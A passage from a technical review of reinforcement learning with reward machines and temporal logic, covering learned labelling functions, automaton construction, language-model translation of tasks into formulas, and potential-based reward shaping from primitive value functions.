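The first environment is a 7 by 7 grid with five kinds of item, two of each, in new random positions every episode. The agent sees a 56 by 56 pixel image centred on itself. The second, FlatWorld, is a continuous plane with coloured circular zones, which also move between episodes. In one group of tasks, the agent must complete several sequences of items, which it may interleave. In the other, it must complete sequences while avoiding one item throughout. After training, Pannacci and colleagues also tested the agent, without further training, on formulas with longer or more numerous sequences.

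They compared the agent with LTL2Action, which was given the true labelling function and so provides an upper bound. They also compared it with a 2020 method by Kuo and colleagues that also needs no labelling function. This method trains a small recurrent network for each proposition and each logical operator, then connects the networks to match the formula's structure, so it never produces an explicit label for a state. The table shows the average total return over five runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

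| Tasks | Learned grounder | True labelling function | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, sequences: as in training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, sequences: 15 steps instead of up to 5 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, sequences: 12 in parallel instead of up to 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Grid, avoidance: as in training | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, avoidance: 5 steps instead of up to 3 | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
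| FlatWorld, sequences: as in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| FlatWorld, sequences: 2 in parallel instead of 1 | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance: as in training | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

In the grid, the grounder converges within a million frames, about 5% of the training run. It converges faster on the avoidance tasks because violations add a second source of feedback. In FlatWorld, its accuracy exceeds 95% but does not reach 100% on the sequence tasks, because it is hard to see exactly when the agent enters a zone. These errors probably contribute to the gap between 0.930 and 0.983.

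All three agents fail on avoidance tasks in FlatWorld, even the one with the true labelling function. The grounder still learns to label more than 95% of states correctly. So an agent can learn the propositions without learning to perform the tasks, as long as its failures produce informative rewards.

All the propositions in these experiments describe the agent's own location, and Pannacci and colleagues leave other kinds to future work. Propositions such as "the drawer is open" or "the box is lifted" would probably be harder to learn this way, because propositional sparsity would leave an untrained robot arm with almost no reward.

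### Learning the automaton as well

*Neural Reward Machines* needs the automaton in advance. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes this requirement by making the two matrices trainable too. It applies a softmax with a temperature between 0 and 1 to keep each row a valid probability distribution. At low temperatures, almost all the probability in a row goes to one entry, so the learned machine behaves nearly like an ordinary automaton.

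The designer chooses only the number of symbols and machine states. In the same two environments as before, the method generally earned more reward than a recurrent network, most clearly on tasks with something to avoid. Using 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. But Dewidar and Umili set the number of symbols to the true value of five, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for many applications.

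The method is useful for learning one task, but it does not give the designer propositions with known meanings. Renaming the symbols and changing the automaton to match leaves the predicted rewards unchanged, so there are always at least 5! = 120 equivalent solutions. To write a new formula, the designer would first have to inspect the states mapped to a symbol, such as "symbol 3", and decide what it stands for. The symbol might also cover two different items that this task never required the agent to tell apart.

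### Replacing propositions with conditions on numbers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) remove the labelling function. The transitions in their machine have arithmetic conditions on the raw state, such as "x is at least 5 and less than 6". Like Olivieri and colleagues' conditions, these suit states made of meaningful numbers rather than images.

One version of the algorithm takes the complete machine as input, and a second takes a list of possible conditions. A third needs only a template, such as a box with unknown limits, and finds the limits. It starts with a single-state machine. Whenever the machine's predicted reward differs from the one the agent receives, the algorithm stores the episode as a counterexample. A general-purpose solver then looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in all the stored episodes, and training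 restarts with that machine.

Krug and Neider prove that the learned machine eventually gives the same rewards as the true machine on essentially all possible episodes. The proof assumes that the agent observes every sequence of states infinitely often and that the template can express the true conditions. In finite environments, the policy also becomes optimal under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

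The experiments used office tasks with a reward after each stage (1, 2 and 10 in one of them) and a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard control problem. The policies were optimal in the discrete office and good but not optimal in the continuous environments. For one office, the solver placed the left edge at x = 4.99995 instead of 5 and the right edge at 6.00046 instead of 6. A person could easily read this result, name it "in the left office" and use it in a new task. Of the methods that learn their own machine, this one seems the most convenient for reuse, but only where simple boxes can describe the propositions.

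### Inferring propositions from behaviour alone

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) replaces labels with the behaviour of an agent that already performs the task optimally, rather than with rewards. If the agent chooses its actions in the same cell with different probabilities after two different histories, the reward machine must be in a different state each time. For example, a warehouse robot might turn left at a crossing before it has picked up a package and right afterwards.

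Each such pair of histories constrains the unknown automaton and labelling function. A solver searches for every combination of the two that satisfies all the constraints. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than |S| × u² add no further constraints, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. In a 4 by 4 grid with four machine states, the bound is 256 steps, but nine steps were enough in their patrol task.

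Even at nine steps, this task produced about 414 million pairs, taking up nearly 25 gigabytes. The active version therefore starts with shorter histories and then queries the optimal agent's actions after selected longer ones. It prefers pairs on which the remaining candidate solutions are most evenly split, since one answer can then eliminate about half of the candidates. This reduced the number of pairs to 292,000 and the total running time from about two hours to one.

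The solver found 36 solutions for the patrol task, all of which group the cells correctly and differ only in how they name the groups. As with fully learnable reward machines, someone still has to assign meanings to the groups. Cells that make no difference to the task end up in one group, whatever they contain. The method needs a finite set of states, a model of the environment and the optimal agent's action probabilities after any history, so Shehab and colleagues describe it as a first step and not a practical system.

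### Which of these methods are offline

None of these methods learned its propositions from a fixed dataset of ordinary trajectories.

| Method | Observes task rewards | Given in advance | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umili and colleagues | Yes, with intermediate levels | Automaton | Agent's own practice |
| Pannacci and colleagues | Yes, mostly at the end | Many LTL formulas | Agent's own practice |
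| Dewidar and Umili | Yes, with a setup modelled on Umili and colleagues | Number of symbols | Agent's own practice |
| Krug and Neider | Yes, after each stage in the office example | Machine, conditions or template | Agent's own practice |
| Shehab and colleagues | No | Environment model, limit on machine states | Queries to an optimal policy |

For the first two methods, this is mainly a choice of experimental setup. Their loss needs only an episode's states, rewards and formula, all of which a designer could store. Someone would have to watch each recorded trajectory and mark when it completes or violates a task. For GeoGrid, that would mean 5,000 judgements per formula instead of 2.5 million individual labels.

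But a fixed dataset would make the shortage of informative episodes worse. Only about 200 of the random GeoGrid trajectories would earn a reward for the three-triangle sequence, far fewer than the labelled examples of "red". The designer could also score the same trajectories against many shorter formulas. The multi-task results suggest that this might work, but Pannacci and colleagues did not test it on a fixed dataset.

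An offline version of Shehab and colleagues' approach would, as they suggest, estimate the optimal agent's action probabilities from recorded trajectories. Those recordings would have to come from an agent already competent at the task, so they would amount to expert demonstrations. Krug and Neider's solver also works on stored episodes, but their algorithm needs new episodes to find errors in its current machine. With any of these methods, a designer who has only unscored recordings of random or generic behaviour still needs some labels.

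## Turning a formula or automaton into a reward

Suppose a designer wants the GeoGrid agent to reach a red object and then a green one, and to stay off blue objects until it has reached the red one. In LTL, the task is

φ = ¬blue U (red ∧ F green).

The formula is true or false of a whole episode, but the agent needs a reward after every step. A program can compute these rewards by translating the formula into an automaton and assigning rewards to the automaton's transitions.

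### From a formula to a reward machine

The translation uses two equivalences that separate the present step from the rest of the trace:

- F ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ X F ψ.
- ψ U χ is equivalent to χ ∨ (ψ ∧ X(ψ U χ)).

Once the agent knows which propositions are true now, it can fill in the present part. What remains is a formula about the following steps, and each different remainder becomes one state of the automaton. For φ, there are four cases:

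- If neither red nor blue is true, φ itself remains.
- If blue is true and red is not, the task has failed.
- If red is true and green is not, F green remains.
- If red and green are both true, the task is complete.

The automaton therefore has four states: u₀ for φ, u₁ for F green, u₂ for success and u₃ for failure. In u₁, "green" leads to u₂ and everything else leaves the state unchanged. To turn the automaton into a reward machine, the designer makes u₂ and u₃ terminal and gives a reward of 1 for entering u₂ and 0 for every other transition. Software can translate the formula into an automaton; Olivieri and colleagues use the LTLf2DFA library.

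Here is the machine on a short trajectory:

| Step | Cell | True propositions | State afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | None | u₀ | – |
| 1 | Green circle | green, circle | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | Empty | None | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | Red triangle | red, triangle | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | Blue circle | blue, circle | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | Green triangle | green, triangle | u₂ | 1 |

The green circle comes too early to count. The blue circle is allowed, because "until" puts no condition on the steps after the red object. With γ = 0.97, the return is 0.97⁵, or about 0.86. If the first object had been blue, the machine would have moved to u₃ and the episode would have ended with no reward.

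Implementations differ on whether the starting state counts. Parac, Ardon and colleagues give the machine the starting state's label, as the LTL definition requires, while Li and colleagues label only the states the agent reaches by acting. An agent that starts on a blue object has already violated φ under the first convention but can still succeed under the second.

A short formula can produce a large machine. Visiting all six objects in any order takes 64 states, one for each set of objects already visited. The GeoGrid task Logic requires the agent to visit both red objects, then both blue ones, then both green ones. This order reduces the machine to ten states because most sets can no longer occur. Twelve of its 18 transitions record progress, and the other six end the episode when the agent visits an object too early.

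### The core loop and the surrogate task

Ground-Compose-Reinforce uses the machine in a simple loop:

1. Observe the starting state s and set the machine to u₀.
2. Choose an action from the policy π(a | s, u) and observe the next state s′.
3. Apply the learned labelling function to get the truth assignment ω̂ = L̂(s′).
4. Advance the machine to u′ = δᵤ(u, ω̂) and compute the reward r = δᵣ(u, ω̂).
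5. Update the policy with ⟨s, u, a, r, s′, u′⟩.
6. Repeat from step 2 with s′ and u′ until the machine reaches a terminal state.

The loop never uses the true labelling function L* or a reward from the environment, so the agent learns the surrogate task, which matches the intended one only as far as L̂ matches L*. If L̂ and L* agree in every state of a trajectory, any machine over these propositions gives the same rewards on that trajectory under both. This holds even for machines that specify sequences that never occur in the grounding dataset.

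For a particular task, the two labellings only have to select the same transitions, even if they disagree on other details. φ doesn't mention shapes, so mistaking a circle for a triangle has no effect, and a false "blue" matters in u₀ but not in u₁. But if L̂ labels the green circle at step 1 as both green and red, the machine goes straight from u₀ to u₂, and the agent gets its reward without having visited a red object.

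The designer can prevent this error by writing red ∧ X F green, which requires the green object to come at a later step. In GeoGrid this excludes no valid trajectory, because no cell has two colours. Parac, Ardon and colleagues do something similar by giving the language model that writes their machines the environment's physical constraints. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, the machine requires the unlocking first, even when the task doesn't mention the lock. This prevents a false "drawer open" from completing the task too early.

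### Finite runs and endless tasks

Researchers originally defined LTL over infinite traces, and much work on control still uses that version. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) translates formulas into Büchi automata, which accept an infinite run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. A reinforcement learning episode is finite, so it can't always show whether such a formula holds.

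| Formula | Can a finite run confirm it for an infinite trace? | Can a finite run refute it? | Meaning on a finite trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| F red | Yes | No | Red is true at some step |
| G ¬triangle | No | Yes | Triangle is never true |
| G F red | No | No | Red is true at the last step |
| F G red | No | No | Red is true at the last step |

On an infinite run, the formula G F red ("always eventually red") means that the agent keeps returning to red objects forever. No finite run can show whether this holds, because an agent that has made 100 visits might never make another, and one that has gone 100 steps without a visit might still make infinitely many. On a finite trace, the same formula means only that the agent ends on a red object, because "always" includes the last step, and "eventually" has only that step left.

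This matters for GeoGrid's Loop task, in which the agent repeatedly visits the red, green and blue triangles in order. Li and colleagues write the task in LTL as "always eventually" followed by the sequence. On a finite trace, all three colours would have to be true at the last step, which is impossible. They used the formula only for a comparison method. To label that method's training data, they counted an event as happening infinitely often if it occurred at least five times in a GeoGrid trajectory or 200 times in a DrawerWorld trajectory.

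Bayat and colleagues can use infinite traces because they compute a controller from a finite model of the system, and a program can analyse the model's endless runs without observing them. An agent that learns from episodes has no such model. For endless tasks, it is simpler to directly write a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for each completed round. Six rounds then receive more reward than five, a preference that a true-or-false formula does not express.

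Finite-trace LTL seems the better choice for tasks with an end and several constraints. To forbid triangles, the designer adds G ¬triangle to the formula, whereas a hand-written machine needs another transition from every state. But the designer must still decide when the episode ends. If the task is F red ∧ G ¬triangle and the machine stops at the first red object, the ban on triangles applies only until then. To enforce it for a fixed period afterwards, the machine must keep running and give the reward at the end of that period.

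### Choosing the rewards

The automaton determines when the agent succeeds or fails, but not how much reward it gets for either. In most of Li and colleagues' tasks with a goal, the agent gets a reward of 1 for success, and the episode ends with a reward of 0 if success becomes impossible. A violation is then no worse than never finishing, so the agent loses nothing by trying.

The Safety task, which forbids triangles, gives −1 for a violation. Ignoring discounting, an attempt that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends on a triangle is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is better than wandering safely only if p is above one half. A penalty therefore discourages risky shortcuts, but it can also discourage an agent that has not yet learned how to succeed from trying. The random GeoGrid trajectories average −0.84 on this task, so an untrained agent gets mostly penalties.

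In Loop and in Hold-Red-Box, where the robot arm lifts a box and holds it as long as possible, the agent can earn the reward repeatedly. Agents can often exploit repeated rewards. If every arrival at a red triangle gave a reward of 1, the agent could step on and off the same triangle to collect more. The machine for Loop prevents this because the machine must pass through its green and blue stages before the red triangle counts again.

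The reward can also include a penalty at each step. Li and colleagues give the example of a machine that subtracts 1 for every step in lava until the agent leaves it. Such penalties can conflict with terminal penalties. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 0.1 per step to the Safety task to encourage speed. With γ = 0.97, the discounted penalty for wandering forever is about 3.2, while stepping on a triangle gives a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that can't yet find the right objects would do best to head for the nearest triangle.

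### Formulas that miss the intended task

A formula's exact meaning may differ from what the designer intended. Several of the LTL formulas that Li and colleagues' paper lists for its comparison method, a policy that imitates stored trajectories, have this problem. Their own method used separate reward machines, so these mistakes don't affect its results. They probably don't explain the comparison method's poor results either, since it also failed on a sequence task with a correct formula.

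For Logic, the formula requires visits to all six objects and adds

(¬blue U red) ∧ (¬green U blue).

The intention is that both red objects come before any blue one, but the first red object already satisfies ¬blue U red. The agent may then visit a blue object and leave the second red one until last. Of the 720 orders in which it can first reach the six objects, the task allows 8 and the formula allows 120. A correct version names each object:

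(¬blue U (red ∧ triangle)) ∧ (¬blue U (red ∧ circle)) ∧ (¬green U (blue ∧ triangle)) ∧ (¬green U (blue ∧ circle)).

The printed formula for Safety requires the red, green and blue triangles but also forbids triangles, so no trajectory can satisfy it. The order of colours also differs between the paper's main task list (red, blue, green) and its English prompt for the same task (red, green, blue).

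The mistake in Show-Green-Box is harder to see. If the green box is in a closed drawer, the robot should open the drawer and then lift the box. The formula contains F(drawer open U box lifted), but "until" holds whenever its second part is true, even if the first part never was, so the expression reduces to F(box lifted). This is harmless in the simulator because the robot can't lift the box through a closed drawer. With a learned labelling function, however, one false "lifted" label would satisfy the formula while the drawer was still closed.

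A formula for "then" can also fail to capture the intended order when its propositions describe lasting conditions. A designer might write "open the left drawer, then the right one" as F(left open ∧ F right open). If both drawers are open at the start, the formula is true before the robot moves. It would have to require that each drawer is first closed and then open.

A program can easily find some of these errors by searching the machine for a path to success that uses only possible combinations of propositions, such as the seven in GeoGrid. It would find no such path for the printed Safety formula. The designer can also run the machine on the labelled grounding dataset and look at the trajectories that receive a reward. This is less useful for a task like Logic, where the average return over 5,000 random trajectories rounds to zero. A few hand-written traces that should fail, such as one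 where the agent visits a blue object between the two red ones, would probably be a better test.

### Translating from English

Many users will not want to write formulas or machines. Li and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, to write reward machines for the four GeoGrid tasks. The prompt described the environment, the five propositions, the output format and the desired reward. Each model made five attempts per task, and the researchers checked every machine by hand. GPT-4o succeeded in every attempt on three tasks but failed all five on the ten-state Logic task, each time because of a single wrong transition. o3 succeeded in all 20 attempts.

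Both models are now old, and the English in this test was unusually precise. The Logic description already specified much of the task by stating that circles and triangles of one colour could come in either order, and that any object out of order should end the episode with a reward of 0.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues used shorter commands, such as "Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball", and a description of the environment. They tested Gemma-4-31B ten times on each of 12 tasks, including the same four from GeoGrid. When the model used its own propositions, 114 of 120 machines gave the same result as an expert's machine on every possible sequence of labels. The other six were malformed, which a program can detect. With the expert's propositions, all 120 were correct. However, they trained the policies in their main experiments with the expert-written machines, so these success rates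 measure only how well the model translates commands into machines.

Performance is much worse on complicated formulas. Bayat and colleagues randomly generated 1,475 LTL formulas and paired each with four English versions, one produced using fixed grammatical rules and three by language models. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a formula equivalent to the original in 67.69% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 62.78%. Adding a few examples raised these figures to 68.98% and 66.75%.

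Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger, had more nested temporal operators or needed larger automata. The length of the English sentence mattered much less. The formula φ above has seven symbols and two levels of temporal operators, while the benchmark's formulas have up to 80 symbols and nine levels. Few people would give a robot a task that complex, so the results don't contradict the near-perfect scores on short tasks. But even when the researchers rewrote benchmark items in familiar terms, as instructions to a robot moving between coloured regions, Opus 4.7 succeeded on only 48.37%.

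Some of the failures come from faulty English paraphrases. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised average success by about nine percentage points when the prompt contained no examples. If language models lose the meaning this often when they rephrase a formula, a person's first description of a task may well be ambiguous too.

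Another common error is to use the wrong propositions. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that general-purpose models often wrote valid LTL with names that did not fit the given context or did not exist in it. GPT-4o succeeded in 8.3% of cases without examples and 14.7% with five, compared with 27.8% for the paper's specialised system. These rates are weak evidence about newer models, but the error is still worth checking for. With a fixed list such as GeoGrid's five propositions, a program can reject any formula that contains another name, but it can't detect that the model wrote "red" where the user meant "red triangle".

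Bayat and colleagues therefore translate each formula back into English using fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it before computing a controller. This should catch missing or reversed conditions. It may not catch the mistake in Logic, because "blue does not hold until red holds" sounds close to what the user wanted. Showing the user one trajectory the formula accepts and one it rejects might work better, though the paper doesn't test this.

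### ARM-FM: generating the labels as well as the machine

The translation methods above still need a labelling function. *ARM-FM* has a foundation model write that too. Given a task description and an image of the environment, one model generates a reward machine, Python code that checks each event, and a short English instruction for each machine state. A second model criticises the result, and the two repeat this for several rounds. A person can optionally approve or correct the output.

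The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction instead of the machine state's index. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar encodings, so the agent can apply what it learns from one to the other. The method adds the machine's reward to the environment's existing reward.

GPT-4o wrote the machines and code for the main experiments. In three difficult grid tasks with keys, doors and obstacles, the agent achieved nearly perfect reward, while a standard agent, a curiosity-driven agent and a language model acting directly made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent with the generated machine consistently collected wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while the same algorithm without it achieved very little. Generated machines also improved success on most of the Meta-World robot tasks. An agent trained on two tasks also solved a third that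 combined familiar subtasks, without more training, which is encouraging but only one example.

These comparisons show that intermediate rewards from a suitable machine help a great deal. However, the generated code reads the simulator's internal state, so the comparisons don't show that the agent could obtain those rewards outside a simulator. *ARM-FM* notes that other yes/no tests could replace the code, so a classifier trained on stored trajectories might work in the same system.

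The paper also tested open models on 1,000 grid tasks. Larger models wrote correct machines and code more often, and Mistral-Small was better at machines than at labelling code. The exact ranking should be read with some caution, because another language model from the Qwen3 family judged the answers, and one of the strongest models tested came from the same family.

### Conditions outside a fixed list

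All of these formulas and machines can use only the propositions for which the agent has a labelling function. Olivieri and colleagues relax this limit with a first-order temporal logic, in which a formula can contain conditions on the state's variables. For a car in a car park with position (x, y), a task might be

G(x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max) ∧ F((x − x_a)² + (y − y_a)² < r_a² ∧ F((x − x_b)² + (y − y_b)² < r_b²)).

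The car must stay between two limits, come within distance r_a of point A, and then come within distance r_b of point B. The program replaces these conditions with the letters p, q and r, and translates the resulting ordinary LTL formula, G p ∧ F(q ∧ F r), into an automaton. At each step, a solver checks which letters are true for the current numbers. If the car is at (3, 4), A is at (3, 5) and r_a is 2, the squared distance is 1, which is less than r_a² = 4, so q is true.

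The user can move a target by changing two numbers, or add a third target by writing another condition, without new labels or a new classifier. The method can also combine different kinds of data, such as positions and database entries, if a suitable solver exists.

The full logic can also compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step, but then no algorithm can decide every question about its formulas. Olivieri and colleagues leave these comparisons out, so a designer cannot directly write a rule such as "never increase the speed by more than 2 in one step", but could add the previous speed to the state instead.

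The experiments used a simulated car and a simulated robot arm, with 20 runs per method for the car. Rewards were rare, so two techniques added artificial experience. One recomputed each step as if the automaton had been in other states, and the other treated the places the agent reached as if they had been its goals. The agent learned the hardest car task only with both techniques.

In DrawerWorld, where the agent observes positions, this approach could replace the label "lifted" with a condition on the box's height and its distance from the gripper. The designer would then have to choose thresholds instead of collecting labels.

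## Making sparse rewards learnable with value functions for single propositions

An agent can't learn from a reward it never earns, even if that reward is correct. In the DrawerWorld task Pickup-Each-Box, the robot must lift the red box, then the blue one, then the green one, and it gets its only reward after the third lift. An untrained arm almost never lifts even the first box, so practically every episode returns 0. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. Li and colleagues compute these from the same stored trajectories that they use to train the labelling function.

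### Why shaping on the machine state is not enough

Potential-based shaping adds reward when a function called the potential rises and subtracts reward when it falls. The potential is higher in situations closer to success. For a reward machine, the simplest potential depends only on the machine state u. Li and colleagues use such a potential as a comparison, following Camacho and colleagues.

To compute it, a program treats each transition of the machine as a single action and repeats the update

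m(u) ← max [γ_RM (r + m(u′))]

until the values stop changing. The maximum runs over the transitions that leave u, r is the reward of the transition, and terminal states keep the value 0. The high-level discount γ_RM accounts for the time that a transition takes. In GeoGrid it is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.737, as if every transition took ten steps. For the three-triangle task, this gives

- m(u₂) = 0.737 × 1 = 0.737,
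- m(u₁) = 0.737 × 0.737 = 0.544,
- m(u₀) = 0.737 × 0.544 = 0.401.

An agent that finds the red triangle raises its potential from 0.401 to 0.544, long before it earns the final reward. But until it finds the triangle, the machine stays in u₀ and the potential at 0.401, so the agent gets the same feedback for walking towards the triangle as for walking away. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their coffee example, with the same effect. Every step before the agent has the coffee earns an extra 0.09, and every later step before it reaches the office earns an extra 0.1. They found that this kind of shaping helped in discrete environments but not in continuous ones.

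Under propositional sparsity, the robot almost never causes even the first transition, so it gets no useful feedback from the machine state. Parac and colleagues extend the potential to an agent that is unsure of its machine state, but their potential still measures only the distance between machine states. To guide an arm towards a box it has never lifted, the potential must also depend on the environment state s.

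### One value function for each proposition and each negation

Each transition has a condition c, such as "red and triangle". Consider the small task of reaching any state where c holds, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 until then. Let V_c(s) be the best expected discounted reward for this task from state s. If the agent needs k steps, V_c(s) = 0.97ᵏ in GeoGrid. The value is 1 if c already holds, 0.97 if it is one step away, about 0.885 if it is four steps away, and 0 if the agent can never reach it. (The pseudocode for Li and colleagues' training procedure gives 0.97ᵏ⁻¹ instead, which makes the values about 3% higher. Their derivation uses 0.97ᵏ, and so do the examples below.)

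Five propositions allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, logically different conditions, too many to learn a value function for each. Li and colleagues therefore learn value functions only for single propositions and their negations, and call these primitive value functions. GeoGrid has 10 and DrawerWorld has 22, and one neural network per environment outputs all their values.

The negations need their own value functions because the value of "not red" is not 1 minus the value of "red". On an empty cell next to a red object, "red" has a value of 0.97. "Not red" already holds there, so its value is 1, not 0.03.

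### Learning the values from stored trajectories

In GeoGrid, Li and colleagues used Fitted Q-Iteration, which learns Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. For each stored step from s to s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards 1 if the proposition is true in s′, and otherwise towards γ times the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′.

Because of this maximum, the network can learn about efficient behaviour from inefficient data. Suppose a random walker moves from cell A to cell B and then wanders for another 39 steps before it reaches a red object. In another trajectory with the same layout, it goes from B to that object in three steps. Fitted Q-Iteration can combine the two and give A the value 0.97⁴, or 0.885, although the first trajectory alone would give it only 0.97⁴⁰, or 0.296. Layouts rarely repeat exactly in GeoGrid, so the network has to generalize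 between similar ones.

For the robot, Li and colleagues used Monte Carlo regression, which trains the network to predict what happened next in the recording. If the operator lifts the red box 100 steps after state s, the target for "red box lifted" is 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 0.78. If no lift follows, the target is 0. The discount factor of 0.9975 is closer to 1 than the one in the grid because robot movements take many more steps. It gives a lift 200 steps away a value of about 0.61, while a discount factor of 0.97 would give it about 0.002.

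They also tried MCQ, a more advanced offline method, but it performed worse than Monte Carlo regression. They attribute this to the small dataset, since 350 trajectories are few for offline reinforcement learning. A method that searches for the best action has to estimate the results of actions missing from the data, and errors in those estimates can carry over into later ones. Monte Carlo regression avoids this because it uses only recorded outcomes.

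Unfortunately, these values depend on the operator's intentions. Suppose the gripper hovers over the red box, and half of such recordings continue with a lift 50 steps later while the other half continue with a movement elsewhere. The average target is then about 0.44, though the robot could achieve 0.88. The value still tends to rise as the gripper approaches the box, which is what shaping needs. The method would work much less well with random trajectories, because the values would reflect how long a random walker takes to reach an object.

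### From single propositions to the value of a whole task

Li and colleagues combine the primitive values in two stages. First they rewrite each condition as an "or" of "and" groups, which is always possible, and estimate its value by two rules from fuzzy logic:

- For "a and b", take the minimum of the two values.
- For "a or b", take the maximum.

The second stage estimates the value of aiming for a particular transition. Suppose its condition is c, its reward is r, and it leads to machine state u′:

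1. If c became true at once, the agent would get r and continue from u′. This is worth about r + γm(u′), where m(u′) is the machine-state value from above.
2. If it takes K steps, the value shrinks to γᴷ(r + γm(u′)). K can be random, and γᴷ counts as 0 if c never becomes true.
3. The expected value is E[γᴷ] × (r + γm(u′)). But E[γᴷ] is exactly V_c(s), since the small task for c pays 1 after K steps.
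4. The agent can choose which transition to aim for, so its potential is the value of the best one:

Φ(s, u) = max [V_c(s) × (r + γm(u′))].

In u₀ of the three-triangle task, when the red triangle is four steps away and no other red object is closer, the minimum rule gives "red and triangle" a value of 0.97⁴, so the potential is 0.97⁴ × 0.97 × 0.544, or about 0.467. At three steps it is 0.481. The table compares the change in this potential with the change in the machine-state potential as the agent approaches and reaches the red triangle. It assumes the green triangle is five steps away when the agent arrives and no other green object is closer.

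| Move | Potential | Change | Change with machine state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 steps away to 3 | 0.467 → 0.481 | +0.014 | 0 |
| From 3 steps away to 2 | 0.481 → 0.496 | +0.015 | 0 |
| From 2 steps away to 1 | 0.496 → 0.512 | +0.015 | 0 |
| Onto the red triangle | 0.512 → 0.614 | +0.103 | +0.143 |

If the agent had first moved from four steps away to five, it would have lost 0.014. The agent therefore gets feedback on every move, even before it has found any triangle.

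The machine-state values are only rough estimates of what comes later. They are based on an assumption of ten steps per stage, whereas two random cells in this grid are about five steps apart on average. If the green triangle is more than 11 steps away, the potential falls when the agent completes the first stage, although it has made progress.

Some machines also give a reward on each step that leaves the machine state unchanged. Li and colleagues adjust the formula for this by assuming that the agent collects the largest such reward, r₀, at every step until it makes the transition. The value of a transition then becomes

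r₀ × (1 − V_c(s)) / (1 − γ) + V_c(s) × (r + γm(u′)).

In the lava example, r₀ is −1. If the exit is four steps away and γ is 0.97, the first term is −(1 − 0.885)/0.03, or about −3.82. This is the total discounted reward for four steps in lava, −(1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + 0.97³).

The formula also works for tasks that never end. In Loop, the transition for the blue triangle gives a reward of 1 and leads back to u₀, so the value of u₀ satisfies m(u₀) = 0.401 × (1 + m(u₀)) and is therefore 0.669. Earlier methods with a progress signal for each proposition applied only to tasks that succeed or fail, and their designers usually wrote the signals by hand.

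### Errors from the minimum and the maximum

Even with perfect primitive values, the two rules can give wrong values. The maximum never overestimates the value of "a or b", because any trajectory that makes a true also makes "a or b" true at the same step or earlier. On the task "a or b", the best policy for a therefore earns at least V_a(s), and the best policy for b earns at least V_b(s), so the value of "a or b" is at least the maximum of the two.

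The maximum can underestimate the value of "or" when outcomes are random. Suppose a single action puts the agent permanently on a red or a green object with equal probability. "Red" and "green" each have a value of 0.485, but "red or green" is certain after one step and has a value of 0.97. The maximum is exact if every action has a predictable result, because the value of "or" is then the value of the proposition the agent can reach sooner.

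The minimum of V_a(s) and V_b(s) never underestimates the value of "a and b". A trajectory that makes both propositions true at some step has made each of them true by then, so the value of "a and b" cannot exceed either V_a(s) or V_b(s).

Here the error can be large even in a predictable grid. Suppose the nearest red object is a circle two steps from the agent, the nearest triangle is blue and also two steps away, and the red triangle is ten steps away. "Red" and "triangle" both have the value 0.97², so the rule gives "red and triangle" a value of 0.941, but the true value is 0.97¹⁰, or 0.737. For conditions that exclude each other, such as "red and green", the true value is 0, but the minimum can still be close to 1.

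This happens because an ordinary value function reflects only the nearest goal, as *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) points out. The value of "red" comes from the circle and the value of "triangle" from the blue triangle, but the agent can't tell from these values that the objects are different. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman solve this problem in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by learning a separate value for each goal, with a large penalty for ending at a goal that doesn't satisfy the task. In the example, "red" then has a penalty at the blue triangle, and "triangle" has one at the red circle. Taking the minimum separately for each object leaves only the red triangle without a penalty, at the correct value of 0.737. However, the agent must learn values for every possible goal, not just for ten literals (propositions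 and their negations).

The Safety task shows a related problem. It forbids triangles, so only the red circle counts as a red object. Most cells contain no triangle, so the value of "not triangle" is close to 1 nearly everywhere and gives almost no guidance. The minimum is therefore usually the value of "red". If the red triangle is the nearer red object, the potential rises as the agent approaches it, even though reaching it ends the episode with −1. More generally, the formula assumes that the agent can aim for one transition without triggering another on the way.

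These proofs apply to exact optimal values. The robot's values are learned from recorded behaviour and can already be too low, so the minimum of two learned values could be too high or too low.

### The guarantee of potential-based shaping

An inaccurate potential need not produce a bad final policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. For a reward machine, the state here is the pair ⟨s, u⟩. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

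(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀,

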